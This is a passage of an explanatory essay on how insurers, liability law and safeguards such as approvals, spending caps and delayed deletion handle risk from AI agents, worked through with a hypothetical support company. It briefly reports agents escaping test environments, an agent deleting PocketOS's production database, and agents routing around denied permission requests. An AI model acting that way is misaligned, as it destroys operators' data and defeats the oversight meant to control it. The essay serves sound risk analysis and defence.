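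AIVSS may not separate risks well enough to rank them. Under CVSS alone, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so the examples form only two groups. But all ten examples assume weak safeguards, and a real company's scores would probably vary more.

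A useful safeguard can also leave the score almost unchanged. OWASP gives 9.7 to an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. Halving the agent's tool-access score would reduce the total only to 9.6, unless the assessor also lowered the CVSS score because the agent could do less damage. An operator deciding whether to remove a permission would learn more by listing what the agent could no longer destroy. OWASP is developing an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, which may suit that decision better.

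### What carries over to agents

The patching studies are good evidence that ranking by severity alone is a wasteful way to handle frequent attacks. Operators could apply the same method to prompt injections by sharing records of attempts, checking which ones worked and updating their defences. This would be harder than for software flaws, which have identification numbers and are the same wherever the software runs. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, and its effect depends on what each company lets its agent do.

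The method helps much less with rare disasters. The third version of EPSS drew on 6.4 million records of exploitation over six and a half years, and its developers could check a forecast after 30 days. The support company has no such records for the loss of its database, and no similar way to check a forecast of it.

Coverage also counts every exploited flaw equally, however much damage it causes. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws, of which 90 cost a company $10,000 each and ten cost $1 million each. Patching the 90 gives 90% coverage but prevents only 8% of the losses, because the other ten account for 92%. None of these studies measured losses, so they compared how well each score predicts attacks, not how much harm each ranking prevents.

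The support company would badly misjudge its safeguards if it compared them by the number of incidents they prevent. Halving wrong refunds (A) prevents 1,000 incidents a year, about half of the total. Removing the agent's permission to delete data (C) prevents an average of one incident every 1,000 years, or 0.00005% of the total. Yet A saves $50,000 a year and C saves $40,000.

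## How do insurers treat losses they cannot price?

An insurer promises to pay for losses that haven't happened yet, and it can go bankrupt if it promises too much. Insurers therefore use both expected harm and worst-case harm. They base most of the premium on expected harm, which they call expected loss. The worst loss they consider plausible determines how much cover they sell and how much capital they keep in reserve for years when claims exceed premiums.

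Suppose the support company wants to insure its database for the full $40 million. If the chance of a loss is 0.1% a year, the expected claim is $40,000 a year. An insurer that charged $40,000 would break even on average. But if this were its only customer, it would also need almost $40 million in reserve. If investors want an extra 6% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs about $2.4 million a year, 60 times the expected claim.

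Pooling makes the cover affordable. With 10,000 similar customers whose losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 19 is below 0.5%. Nineteen claims would cost $760 million. Premiums supply $400 million of that, so the insurer needs a reserve of $360 million, and holding it costs $2,160 per customer. Before expenses and profit, the premium comes to $42,160, slightly more than the expected loss of $40,000.

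### How bad could one fire be?

Property insurers estimate the worst plausible loss at a single site in at least two ways. For example, a factory might have a production hall worth $70 million and a warehouse worth $30 million, separated by a thick fire wall, with sprinklers and a fire station nearby. If all these protections work, a fire might cost $1 million.

The probable maximum loss assumes that one important protection fails but the others work. If the sprinklers fail and firefighters arrive on time, the loss might be $20 million. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the sprinklers fail, the firefighters come late, and the fire burns until it is stopped by a barrier that works without equipment or people. In this example, the barrier is a wall and the loss is $70 million. Insurers define these terms differently. Those that cover storms and earthquakes often use "probable maximum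 loss" for a loss expected once in a stated number of years, such as 250.

An insurer willing to lose at most $50 million on one factory could sell that much cover and leave the rest to other insurers. It could also insure the whole factory and pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

Both figures leave out disasters the insurer considers too unlikely, so neither is a strict worst case. For example, an explosion could break the wall and destroy the whole $100 million site, but the insurer doesn't count that loss.

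Better sprinklers would not reduce the maximum foreseeable loss, but a second wall through the middle of the production hall would halve it. A filter on an agent's messages is like a sprinkler, because it may fail when the company needs it. Removing the agent's permission to delete data (C) is more like a wall. If the agent keeps that permission but the company has good backups, the probable maximum loss from a deletion might be the $1 million cost of recovery. The maximum foreseeable loss would still be $40 million if the agent could also reach the backups.

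### Value at risk and expected shortfall

For a whole year's losses, insurers use measures that depend on probabilities. Value at risk is the loss that a company will stay within in a stated share of years, such as 99%. If L is the year's loss and α is that share,

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining, worst share of years:

ES(α) = 1 ÷ (1 − α) × the integral of VaR(u) from u = α to u = 1

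This calculation leaves out the support company's refunds and assumes that a leak and the loss of the database never happen in the same year. The company then has a 97.9% chance of losing nothing, a 2% chance of losing $3 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $40 million. The worst 1% of years consists of 0.1% with a destroyed database and 0.9% with a leak, so the expected shortfall is (0.1 × $40 million + 0.9 × $3 million) ÷ 1 = $6.7 million.

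| Safeguard | Expected harm | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $3 million | $6.7 million |
| B (halves the likelihood of a leak) | $70,000 | $3 million | $6.7 million |
| C (no permission to delete data) | $60,000 | $3 million | $3 million |

Value at risk gives no reason to buy either safeguard. If the database were worth $400 million, value at risk would still be $3 million, because a loss with a 0.1% chance lies beyond the 99% mark, whatever its size. Expected shortfall would rise to $42.7 million. Safeguard B doesn't reduce expected shortfall because even half as many leaks would fill the rest of the worst 1% of years.

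Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one in 200 years, a standard called 99.5% value at risk over one year. Switzerland uses 99% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years. No insurer has 200 years of comparable records, even for storms, so insurers estimate these losses with models. For AI agents, whose underlying models may change every few months, estimating a 1-in-200-year loss is mostly a matter of judgment.

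Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, also uses a method closer to worst-case reasoning. Its realistic disaster scenarios describe particular events, such as a hurricane hitting Miami or an earthquake in Los Angeles, and each syndicate estimates what it would have to pay. A syndicate can do this without knowing how likely the event is, but the method only works for disasters that someone has thought to list. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Lloyd's and regulators commission such scenarios for AI.

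### When one fault hits many customers

Pooling depends on losses being largely independent. Suppose instead that all 10,000 customers run their agents on the same model, and that each year a fault in the model has a 1% chance of destroying the databases of a tenth of the customers. Each customer's risk is still 0.1%, and the insurer's expected loss is still $400 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $760 million to $40 billion. The insurer needs $39.6 billion in reserve, which costs $237,600 per customer and raises the premium to $277,600. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of exposure to a single event.

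Accumulation can change which safeguard the support company should buy first. If C makes insurance for the database unnecessary, it saves an insured company $42,160 a year when losses are independent, less than the $50,000 that A saves by halving wrong refunds. With the shared fault, C saves $277,600. The saving is larger because someone has to hold capital against the disaster, even though the company's own database is no more valuable and no more likely to be destroyed. The premium includes the annual cost of that capital, so the company can compare it with the cost of refunds. The comparison only helps if the insurer lowers the premium for companies that adopt the safeguard.

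A 1-in-200-year standard can miss accumulation completely. If the fault had a 0.4% chance each year and hit a quarter of the customers, the expected loss would be the same, but 99.6% of years would have no claims. The 99.5% value at risk would therefore be zero, even though the event would cost $100 billion. Expected shortfall at the same level, which is the average loss across the worst 0.5% of years, would be $80 billion.

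According to Trout and colleagues, three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this concentration is the one truly new insurance problem that AI creates. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by covering houses in different regions, and it can estimate damage from wind speed. A faulty model update could affect a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Singapore on the same day, and insurers have no comparable measure for predicting the losses. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers this kind of accumulated loss across many policyholders.

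My example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because companies give their agents different permissions and the same fault would do different amounts of damage. Many companies would lose nothing from the fault if their agents couldn't delete data. Limits on access therefore protect the insurer's whole pool as well as each company.

### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an older policy neither includes nor excludes the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, sells insurance for agents and would benefit if companies decided their existing policies weren't enough.

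Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a standard form became available in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. By mid-2026, there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force across 49 states, according to figures cited in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Erin Kenneally, an AI-risk entrepreneur, cautioned in an interview with Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying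 it.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were also reviewing and adapting their policy wording after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments. Insurers have to decide whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. For example, a policy that covers only unauthorized access might not pay when the support company's own agent deletes a database using a valid password.

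A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Leung and colleagues list limits of $25 million for a liability policy from Armilla and $50 million for one from AIUC, which ties its cover to an audit. The loss of the support company's $40 million database would exceed Armilla's limit but fit within AIUC's, if the policy wording covered the deletion. A developer facing claims from thousands of customers would quickly exhaust either policy.

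Leung and colleagues found 461 cases in which an insurer had a public position on a particular AI threat. The insurer claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of these cases, was silent or ambiguous in 28%, and excluded it in 20%. These figures describe what insurers advertise or file, not what they pay. Leung and colleagues expect they would find much less cover in actual contracts.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a stronger US market. Allen worries that companies will hold back from using AI if they can't insure it. Holding back may hurt them, but it could also be useful caution if the uninsured risks are real.

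### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. It warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and referred to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

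Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over an omission. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is better evidence that Anthropic can't count on insurance to pay for one, since the company knows what cover it has and what it has tried to buy.

According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the filing also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover. That loss was large but far from catastrophic, and it came from a familiar kind of lawsuit. A developer's losses can exceed its insurance long before they reach the scale of the disasters the filing describes.

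### What a refusal to insure shows

An insurer might turn down AI risks because the worst losses would be extreme, because it has too little data, or because it sees better business elsewhere. If the worst losses would be extreme, an operator has a strong reason to limit an agent's access first. If the insurer lacks data, nobody knows whether those losses would be extreme. If it prefers other business, the operator can learn almost nothing about the agent from the refusal.

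The size of the losses can explain why insurers set low limits and exclude failures at a model provider. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by Leung and colleagues, distinguished a very large loss at one customer, which insurers may be able to absorb, from a provider's mistake that hits many customers at once. If the average loss is infinite, no premium is enough. But the risk of huge losses doesn't explain Berkley's wording, which would exclude even a small claim if it involved AI. An insurer worried only about huge losses could cap its payments at $1 million and keep selling the coverage.

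Missing data is a better explanation for such broad exclusions. EconoFact compares AI to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lacked reliable records and the risks changed quickly. Yet insurers have sometimes estimated risks with very little data. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites nuclear power in the 1970s, when insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation and a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout thinks the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude, although few serious accidents have occurred to check it against. Insurers can also test an AI agent far more cheaply than a reactor. Trout considers the speed of change a bigger obstacle than the lack of past losses.

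There is also evidence that insurers are being commercially cautious. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, so it may only have wanted the option to use them. Leung and colleagues note that many risks excluded by one insurer are covered by another, which suggests that those risks are insurable. They also cite a comparison of insurance products with 3,054 public incidents, which found that the most widely covered risks were not the most common. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Companies rarely publicize model drift, so the difference may partly reflect what gets reported.

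Insurers can also change what they will cover faster than the risk changes. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism without pricing it. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, many limited or stopped selling that cover. The attacks were a good reason to raise their estimates of the risk, but didn't suddenly make every office building uninsurable.

A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's worst case is severe. An operator can learn more by asking what terms the insurer would accept. If the insurer will sell $10 million of cover but not $40 million, it is probably limited by capital. If it will cover the agent only without permission to delete data, it would rather lose the business than go without that safeguard. If it won't insure any agent at any price, its refusal is mainly evidence about the insurer, not about this agent's risk.

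Even the conditions that insurers set may be poorly suited to agents. Kenneally reviewed 357 public AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls, such as patching or multi-factor authentication, would not have helped in 329 (92%). She made the judgments herself, and her company sells risk evidence to insurers. Still, discounts for those controls would do little to prevent an authorized agent from making a disastrous decision.

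### Public backstops and capped liability

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could withstand catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, they expect governments to provide most of the cover. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew and companies stopped adopting AI. This is a worst-case scenario from an organization with an interest in expanding insurance, but insurers' withdrawal after 2001 makes another sudden withdrawal plausible.

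The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 to help start a nuclear power industry. Reactor operators are strictly liable up to a limit, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The first layer of cover is now about $500 million of private insurance, which the operator buys for each site. If an accident costs more, all US operators must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they run, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, has a similar structure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists its layers as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states together.

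Trout and colleagues consider a government backstop for AI one of several mechanisms worth exploring. It would need a definition of the event that triggers payment, which is easier to write for a release of radiation than for an AI incident. Leung and colleagues describe the same difficulty for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. A provider's outage would be an easy trigger to verify, but it may cause little damage, and a model could cause great damage without one.

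A more basic objection is that a cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that Price-Anderson's cap limits what operators pay but not the damage an accident can do. From 1959 to 1982, the cap was $560 million. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) cites a 1990 study that treated the cap as a subsidy to nuclear power.

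Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster and could halve that chance for $20 million a year. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if the law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $5 million a year, and a developer that considers only its own costs will not buy it.

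The cap matters less for a developer that couldn't pay anyway. If it has $1 billion in assets, bankruptcy limits its losses to that amount with or without a legal cap. Trout calls such companies "judgment-proof" and argues that insurance can improve their incentives, because insurers must hold capital for disasters and have reason to inspect their customers. In nuclear power, serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout attributes part of the decline to insurers. Their contribution is hard to measure because regulators were inspecting the same plants.

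A government could cap liability without weakening the incentive to adopt the safeguard if it charged for the cover it provided. In the example, the expected harm above the $1 billion cap is $90 million a year. If the government charged that amount and halved the fee for developers with the safeguard, a developer that adopted it would save $45 million in fees and $5 million in expected liability. The total of $50 million equals the expected harm the safeguard prevents. But to set the fee, the government would have to estimate the same probability that private insurers couldn't.

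Price-Anderson's second layer avoids this problem by collecting money after an accident. Nobody has to estimate the odds in advance, and each operator has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. Trout proposes something similar for AI developers, a mutual insurer that they would own together, although it would charge premiums in advance. With only a few large developers, the pool would be small, and a disaster that bankrupted one might leave the others unable or unwilling to pay. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure against human extinction. They suggest covering lesser disasters with similar causes, so that insurers have a reason to help prevent both.

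## Does irreversible harm need a different rule?

Irreversible harm is harm that no later repair or payment can undo, and some writers argue against using averages to judge it. An insurer with thousands of customers can treat a destroyed database as a normal cost of business, but the company that owned the database may go bankrupt.

The usual defence of expected harm is that actual losses approach the average over many repetitions. The support company's agent issues about 2,000 wrong refunds of $50 a year, so the yearly total stays close to $100,000. The defence works here because the company can absorb each loss and the losses add up. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that the long-run rate of gain matches the expected value when gains and losses add up, but not when each result multiplies whatever the player has left.

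*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats Peters's example of a game in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If many players start with $100, after 100 rounds the median player has 52 cents, while the average is about $13,150 because a few very lucky players hold almost all the money.

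The players could avoid this by betting less. If they stake only a quarter of their wealth each round, a win multiplies it by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. The median player then has $186 after 100 rounds. The odds are the same, but each loss takes away a much smaller share of their wealth.

### Repeated chances of ruin

Some losses make recovery impossible. If the chance of such a loss is a constant p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

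| Chance of ruin each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 74.0% | 36.6% |

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out that with repeated exposure to a risk of total ruin, the chance of survival approaches zero, even if the risk is only one in ten thousand each time. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable.

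The mathematics is correct for a constant risk taken forever. But a company with a 0.01% annual risk will probably close for some other reason long before that risk ruins it. The risk may also fall. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the company has a 98% chance of never being ruined.

The argument is stronger when many risks are taken at once. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) warns against analysing each risk in isolation, since someone who smokes, rides a motorcycle, pilots their own propeller plane and joins the mafia will almost certainly die young. Suppose a company approves 20 agents one at a time, each with a 0.1% annual chance of bankrupting it. Each decision looks reasonable, but together the agents have an 18% chance of bankrupting the company within ten years. The book recommends deciding how long something should last and checking how much each exposure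 shortens its life expectancy. Going from one such agent to 20 would cut the company's life expectancy from 1,000 years to about 50.

A company can take all this into account and still use expected harm, provided that it counts everything it would lose. Suppose it earns $5 million a year, and a new agent would add $200,000 a year but carry a 1% annual chance of bankruptcy. If the company counts only one year's lost profit, the expected harm is $50,000, which is less than the $200,000 gain. But bankruptcy would end the later profits too. At a 5% annual discount rate, the company's future profits are worth $100 million without the agent and about $86 million with it.

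Taleb and colleagues argue that this kind of accounting fails when harm is permanent, because such harm is infinite and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to choose between safeguards, since a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-million chance would have the same infinite expected harm. They apply the argument only to ruin on the scale of a whole society or the planet, and accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms whose risks are easy to calculate. The support company's bankruptcy would be a local, finite loss, although its risk is hard to calculate.

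### How one attack raises every factor

Nagaraj and Lee reach the view that irreversible harm needs separate treatment by a different route. They begin with their formula for the expected harm from one session, which in full is:

expected harm = [1 − (1 − h)ᵀ] × [magnitude × (1 − ψ)] × blast radius

Here h is the chance that any one step is harmful, and T is the number of steps. Recoverability, ψ, is the chance that someone notices the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it.

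Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small, which would mean it more than doubles. The probability less than doubles under their formula. If the chance of a harmful action in T steps is P, the chance in twice as many steps is 2P − P², which is always less than 2P. The risk could more than double if later steps were more dangerous, perhaps because the agent was building on its own mistakes, but h is constant in the formula.

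Multiplying the separate averages of the three factors understates the expected harm because an attack can raise all three at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises h for financial harm from 0.4% to 18%, cuts recoverability from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. The table applies those values to a 12-step session, assuming a harmful action costs $10,000 before any recovery.

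| | Ordinary session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Severity after recovery | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm | $70 | $17,000 |

If 3% of sessions come under attack, the expected harm is $579 a session. Calculating each factor separately gives a 7.3% chance of harm, an average severity of $3,745 when harm occurs and an average blast radius of 1.045. Multiplying them gives $285, about half the true figure.

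The full simulation, which also includes rare, very large payments, produced a similar gap, with a true expected loss 2.1 times the product of the averages. One session in 1,000 lost at least $373,084, or 210 times the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so neither ratio is an estimate for a real agent.

With the same values, a time limit helps little against attacks. Cutting a session from 12 steps to six halves the chance of harm in an ordinary session, to 2.4%, but the chance in an attacked session is still 70%.

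### The case that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee model a company that has three safeguards for its AI agent. Review catches harmful actions, rollback undoes them or limits their reach, and prevention makes the most dangerous actions impossible. The company also sets a limit on expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if irreversible losses are large and frequent enough to break this limit by themselves, the company must use prevention, because no amount of review or rollback can bring the agent within the limit.

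The proof divides the financial loss into a recoverable part and an irreversible part. As the company spends more on review and rollback, the recoverable part shrinks towards zero. The irreversible part stays the same, because an assumption labelled A3 says that only prevention affects it. The expected shortfall therefore can't fall below that of the irreversible part alone. If each irreversible loss costs at least θ, and one occurs in a share p of sessions that is smaller than 1%, the expected shortfall is at least

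θ × p ÷ 1%

In the example, θ is $50,000 and p is 0.594%, which gives about $29,700. The simulated figure is $147,979, because most of the losses are well above the minimum. The company's limit is $2,500, so the agent fails.

The main conclusion, that more review won't help, follows directly from A3, which assumes that review has no effect on irreversible losses. The rest of the proof shows how to calculate when those losses are too large to accept without prevention. If every irreversible loss cost exactly $50,000 and occurred in fewer than one session in 2,000, the agent could stay within the $2,500 limit without prevention. The theorem therefore depends on how likely the losses are, and it does not support a strict worst-case rule, which would put prevention first at any probability.

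The assumption is reasonable for rollback, since nobody can recall a stolen dataset, and for review after the action, but it is wrong for review before the action. In Nagaraj and Lee's own earlier simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, including irreversible ones. They acknowledge that if review stops an irreversible action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. They also acknowledge that their result is a claim about how a particular system works, "not a universal law".

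Whether review can work in practice then depends on how reliable it is. To bring $147,979 down to $2,500, it would have to stop 98.3% of irreversible losses, assuming it caught large and small ones equally often. Prevention has to be about as reliable. The cheapest acceptable plan in the model makes 99.1% of the irreversible actions impossible, and a reviewer who stopped 99.1% of them would reduce the expected shortfall just as much.

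In the earlier simulation, even the best review failed to block an irreversible loss in about 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 irreversible losses. Repetition makes a modest failure rate unacceptable here too, although no single loss would ruin the company.

### Is human approval a form of prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee treat human review as a way of detecting harm, but they count sending irreversible actions through "a separate non-agentic path with its own authorisation" as prevention. In both cases, a person decides before the action happens.

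Suppose the support agent's next step is to delete some old records. In one design, it prepares the command and an engineer clicks "approve". In another, the agent has no permission to delete anything, so it files a request, and an engineer who agrees logs in and deletes the records. If the engineer isn't paying attention, the records will be deleted in the first design but not in the second. The first design also gives the agent a credential that can delete data, so it may find a way around the approval step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents by design look for another path after someone denies a request.

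An approval button therefore works early enough to prevent irreversible harm, but only if the person using it refuses dangerous commands. In the Anthropic study, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check would have blocked 89%. If those rates applied in Nagaraj and Lee's model, the expected shortfall would be about $128,000 with the testers and $16,000 with the automated check, both far above the $2,500 limit.

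Other evidence suggests that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script would authorize whatever code it contained. All 290 reports describe problems, so they can't show how often approval prevents one.

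Attackers can make approval even less reliable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A company that measures how well its reviewers do on ordinary requests may therefore overestimate how many malicious ones they will catch.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, and ask for extra confirmation when it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a guard based on a five-level scale of reversibility. In the 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, the guard stopped that action for approval every time, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing stopped it in 18. The guard added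 only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The sample of attacks is small, and stopping an action only helps if the reviewer refuses it, but the result suggests that a company can focus its reviewers on actions that are hard to undo without missing many dangerous ones.

The support company would still have to choose which irreversible actions need approval. If 0.8% of its agent's million actions a year are irreversible, requiring approval for all of them would mean 22 requests a day, mostly for emails. If the company required approval only for deletions from the production database, an engineer might see one request a month and have time to check it properly.

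### Making destructive actions reversible

A company can also change what happens after an agent acts. For example, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and that after PocketOS lost its database, Railway added this delay to the programming interface the agent had used and also delayed the deletion of backups.

In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the delay moves a deletion from the irreversible part of the loss to the recoverable part, which review and rollback can reduce. If the support company has a 95% chance of noticing a deleted database within 48 hours and a 98% chance of then restoring it, recoverability is about 93%. The expected harm from losing the database falls from $40,000 a year to $2,760, plus the cost of the interruption. The delay is then nearly as good as removing the agent's permission to delete data (C), and the agent can still delete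 records it no longer needs. The worst case is still $40 million, because the company might notice too late or fail to restore the data.

A delay works best for damage that people notice quickly. Customers would report a missing database within minutes, but might not spot a few thousand altered addresses for weeks. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes also gives the company a chance to cancel one that contains another customer's details, which it can't do after the email is sent.

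The agent also must not be able to cancel delays or delete backups, because an attacker who controls it could then do the same. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the backups appeared to be gone too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. Railway later restored the data. It keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. Whether the loss was irreversible depended on the design of Railway's systems, which PocketOS evidently didn't know in detail.

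*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that automatically takes a snapshot before an agent deletes or overwrites a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. The paper acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails, published messages or changes to another company's systems, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi found in experiments with files, databases and browsers that even inside a company's own systems, recovery depends on what was saved and what changed afterwards. If the support company restores a 9 a.m. snapshot at noon, it may lose three hours of orders.

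Spending caps suit payments, which a company often can't reverse. A cap works like the smaller stake in Peters's gamble. If the company can easily absorb the most an agent could lose, it can go back to comparing safeguards by expected harm. The payment system has to enforce the cap, since an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. The company also needs a cap for longer periods, because a limit of $10,000 a day would still allow a loss of $300,000 in 30 days if nobody noticed.

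### Irreversibility comes in degrees

Any special rule for irreversible harm must specify which harms it covers. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. The usual concern is how much it would cost to restore what was lost, which is "a continuum, not a dichotomy". Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for a special rule. On this view, irreversibility makes a harm worse mainly when the harm is already serious.

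The same is true of agents. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a category for actions that an agent can't undo but can make up for, such as sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. Even experts may disagree about where an action belongs. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the tool's own label implied a different rating. An AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the ratings in their registry. The right rating can also depend on how an agent uses a tool, since the same email function can send an apology to one customer or the whole customer list to a stranger.

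If the support company put every irreversible harm first, it would spend its money checking thousands of routine emails before dealing with a week-long outage that would cost far more but leave no permanent damage. Nagaraj and Lee avoid this by counting only irreversible losses above a minimum size. They also argue that financial reserves are no use against irreversible harm, but their main example is a payment with a median size of $80,000 that a financial company can't take back. The company can replace that money from its reserves, so the harm to the company is reversible even though the payment isn't.

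Their argument is more convincing for leaked medical records, because paying the patients doesn't make the records private again. Sunstein describes a similar idea in environmental ethics, where people who mourn an extinct species mean they have lost something different in kind from money. Any dollar figure for such a loss includes a judgment about what privacy or a species is worth. Nagaraj and Lee therefore set separate limits for financial loss, exposed data and breaches of compliance rules. A company can then still use likelihoods within each category, but it can't use savings on refunds to justify more leaks.

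Another reason to give irreversible actions extra weight is that waiting may bring better information. Sunstein discusses the economists Arrow and Fisher's argument about whether to log a redwood forest. Loggers who wait can still cut the trees later, but they can't undo the cutting. The value of being able to decide later is called option value.

Suppose the support agent proposes to delete some old records permanently. Keeping them would cost $20,000 in storage, $5,000 of it in the first year. There is a 10% chance that the company will need them, in which case deleting them would cost it $150,000. The company will know within a year whether it needs them.

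| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the records permanently | $20,000 |
| Delete them now | $15,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $6,500 |

Waiting a year looks better than deleting the records now, though deleting them now looks better than keeping them permanently. Waiting costs only $5,000 for the first year, plus a 10% chance of paying the other $15,000. The company still compares expected costs, but it includes the option to wait. Arrow and Fisher likewise adjusted the expected benefits of an irreversible decision and still decided by comparing expected benefits.

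Precautions can cause irreversible harm too. Sunstein notes that cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires unrecoverable investments and may increase the use of nuclear power, which carries permanent risks. Likewise, if the support agent needs human approval to freeze an account, a customer who reports a theft at 3 a.m. may lose the money before anyone is awake to approve the freeze.

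## When does precaution justify acting on the worst case?

"Better safe than sorry" offers little guidance when a precaution can itself do permanent harm. Regulators and philosophers have spent decades trying to turn the phrase into a usable rule, called the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease, and the proof came too late to protect many of the people exposed.

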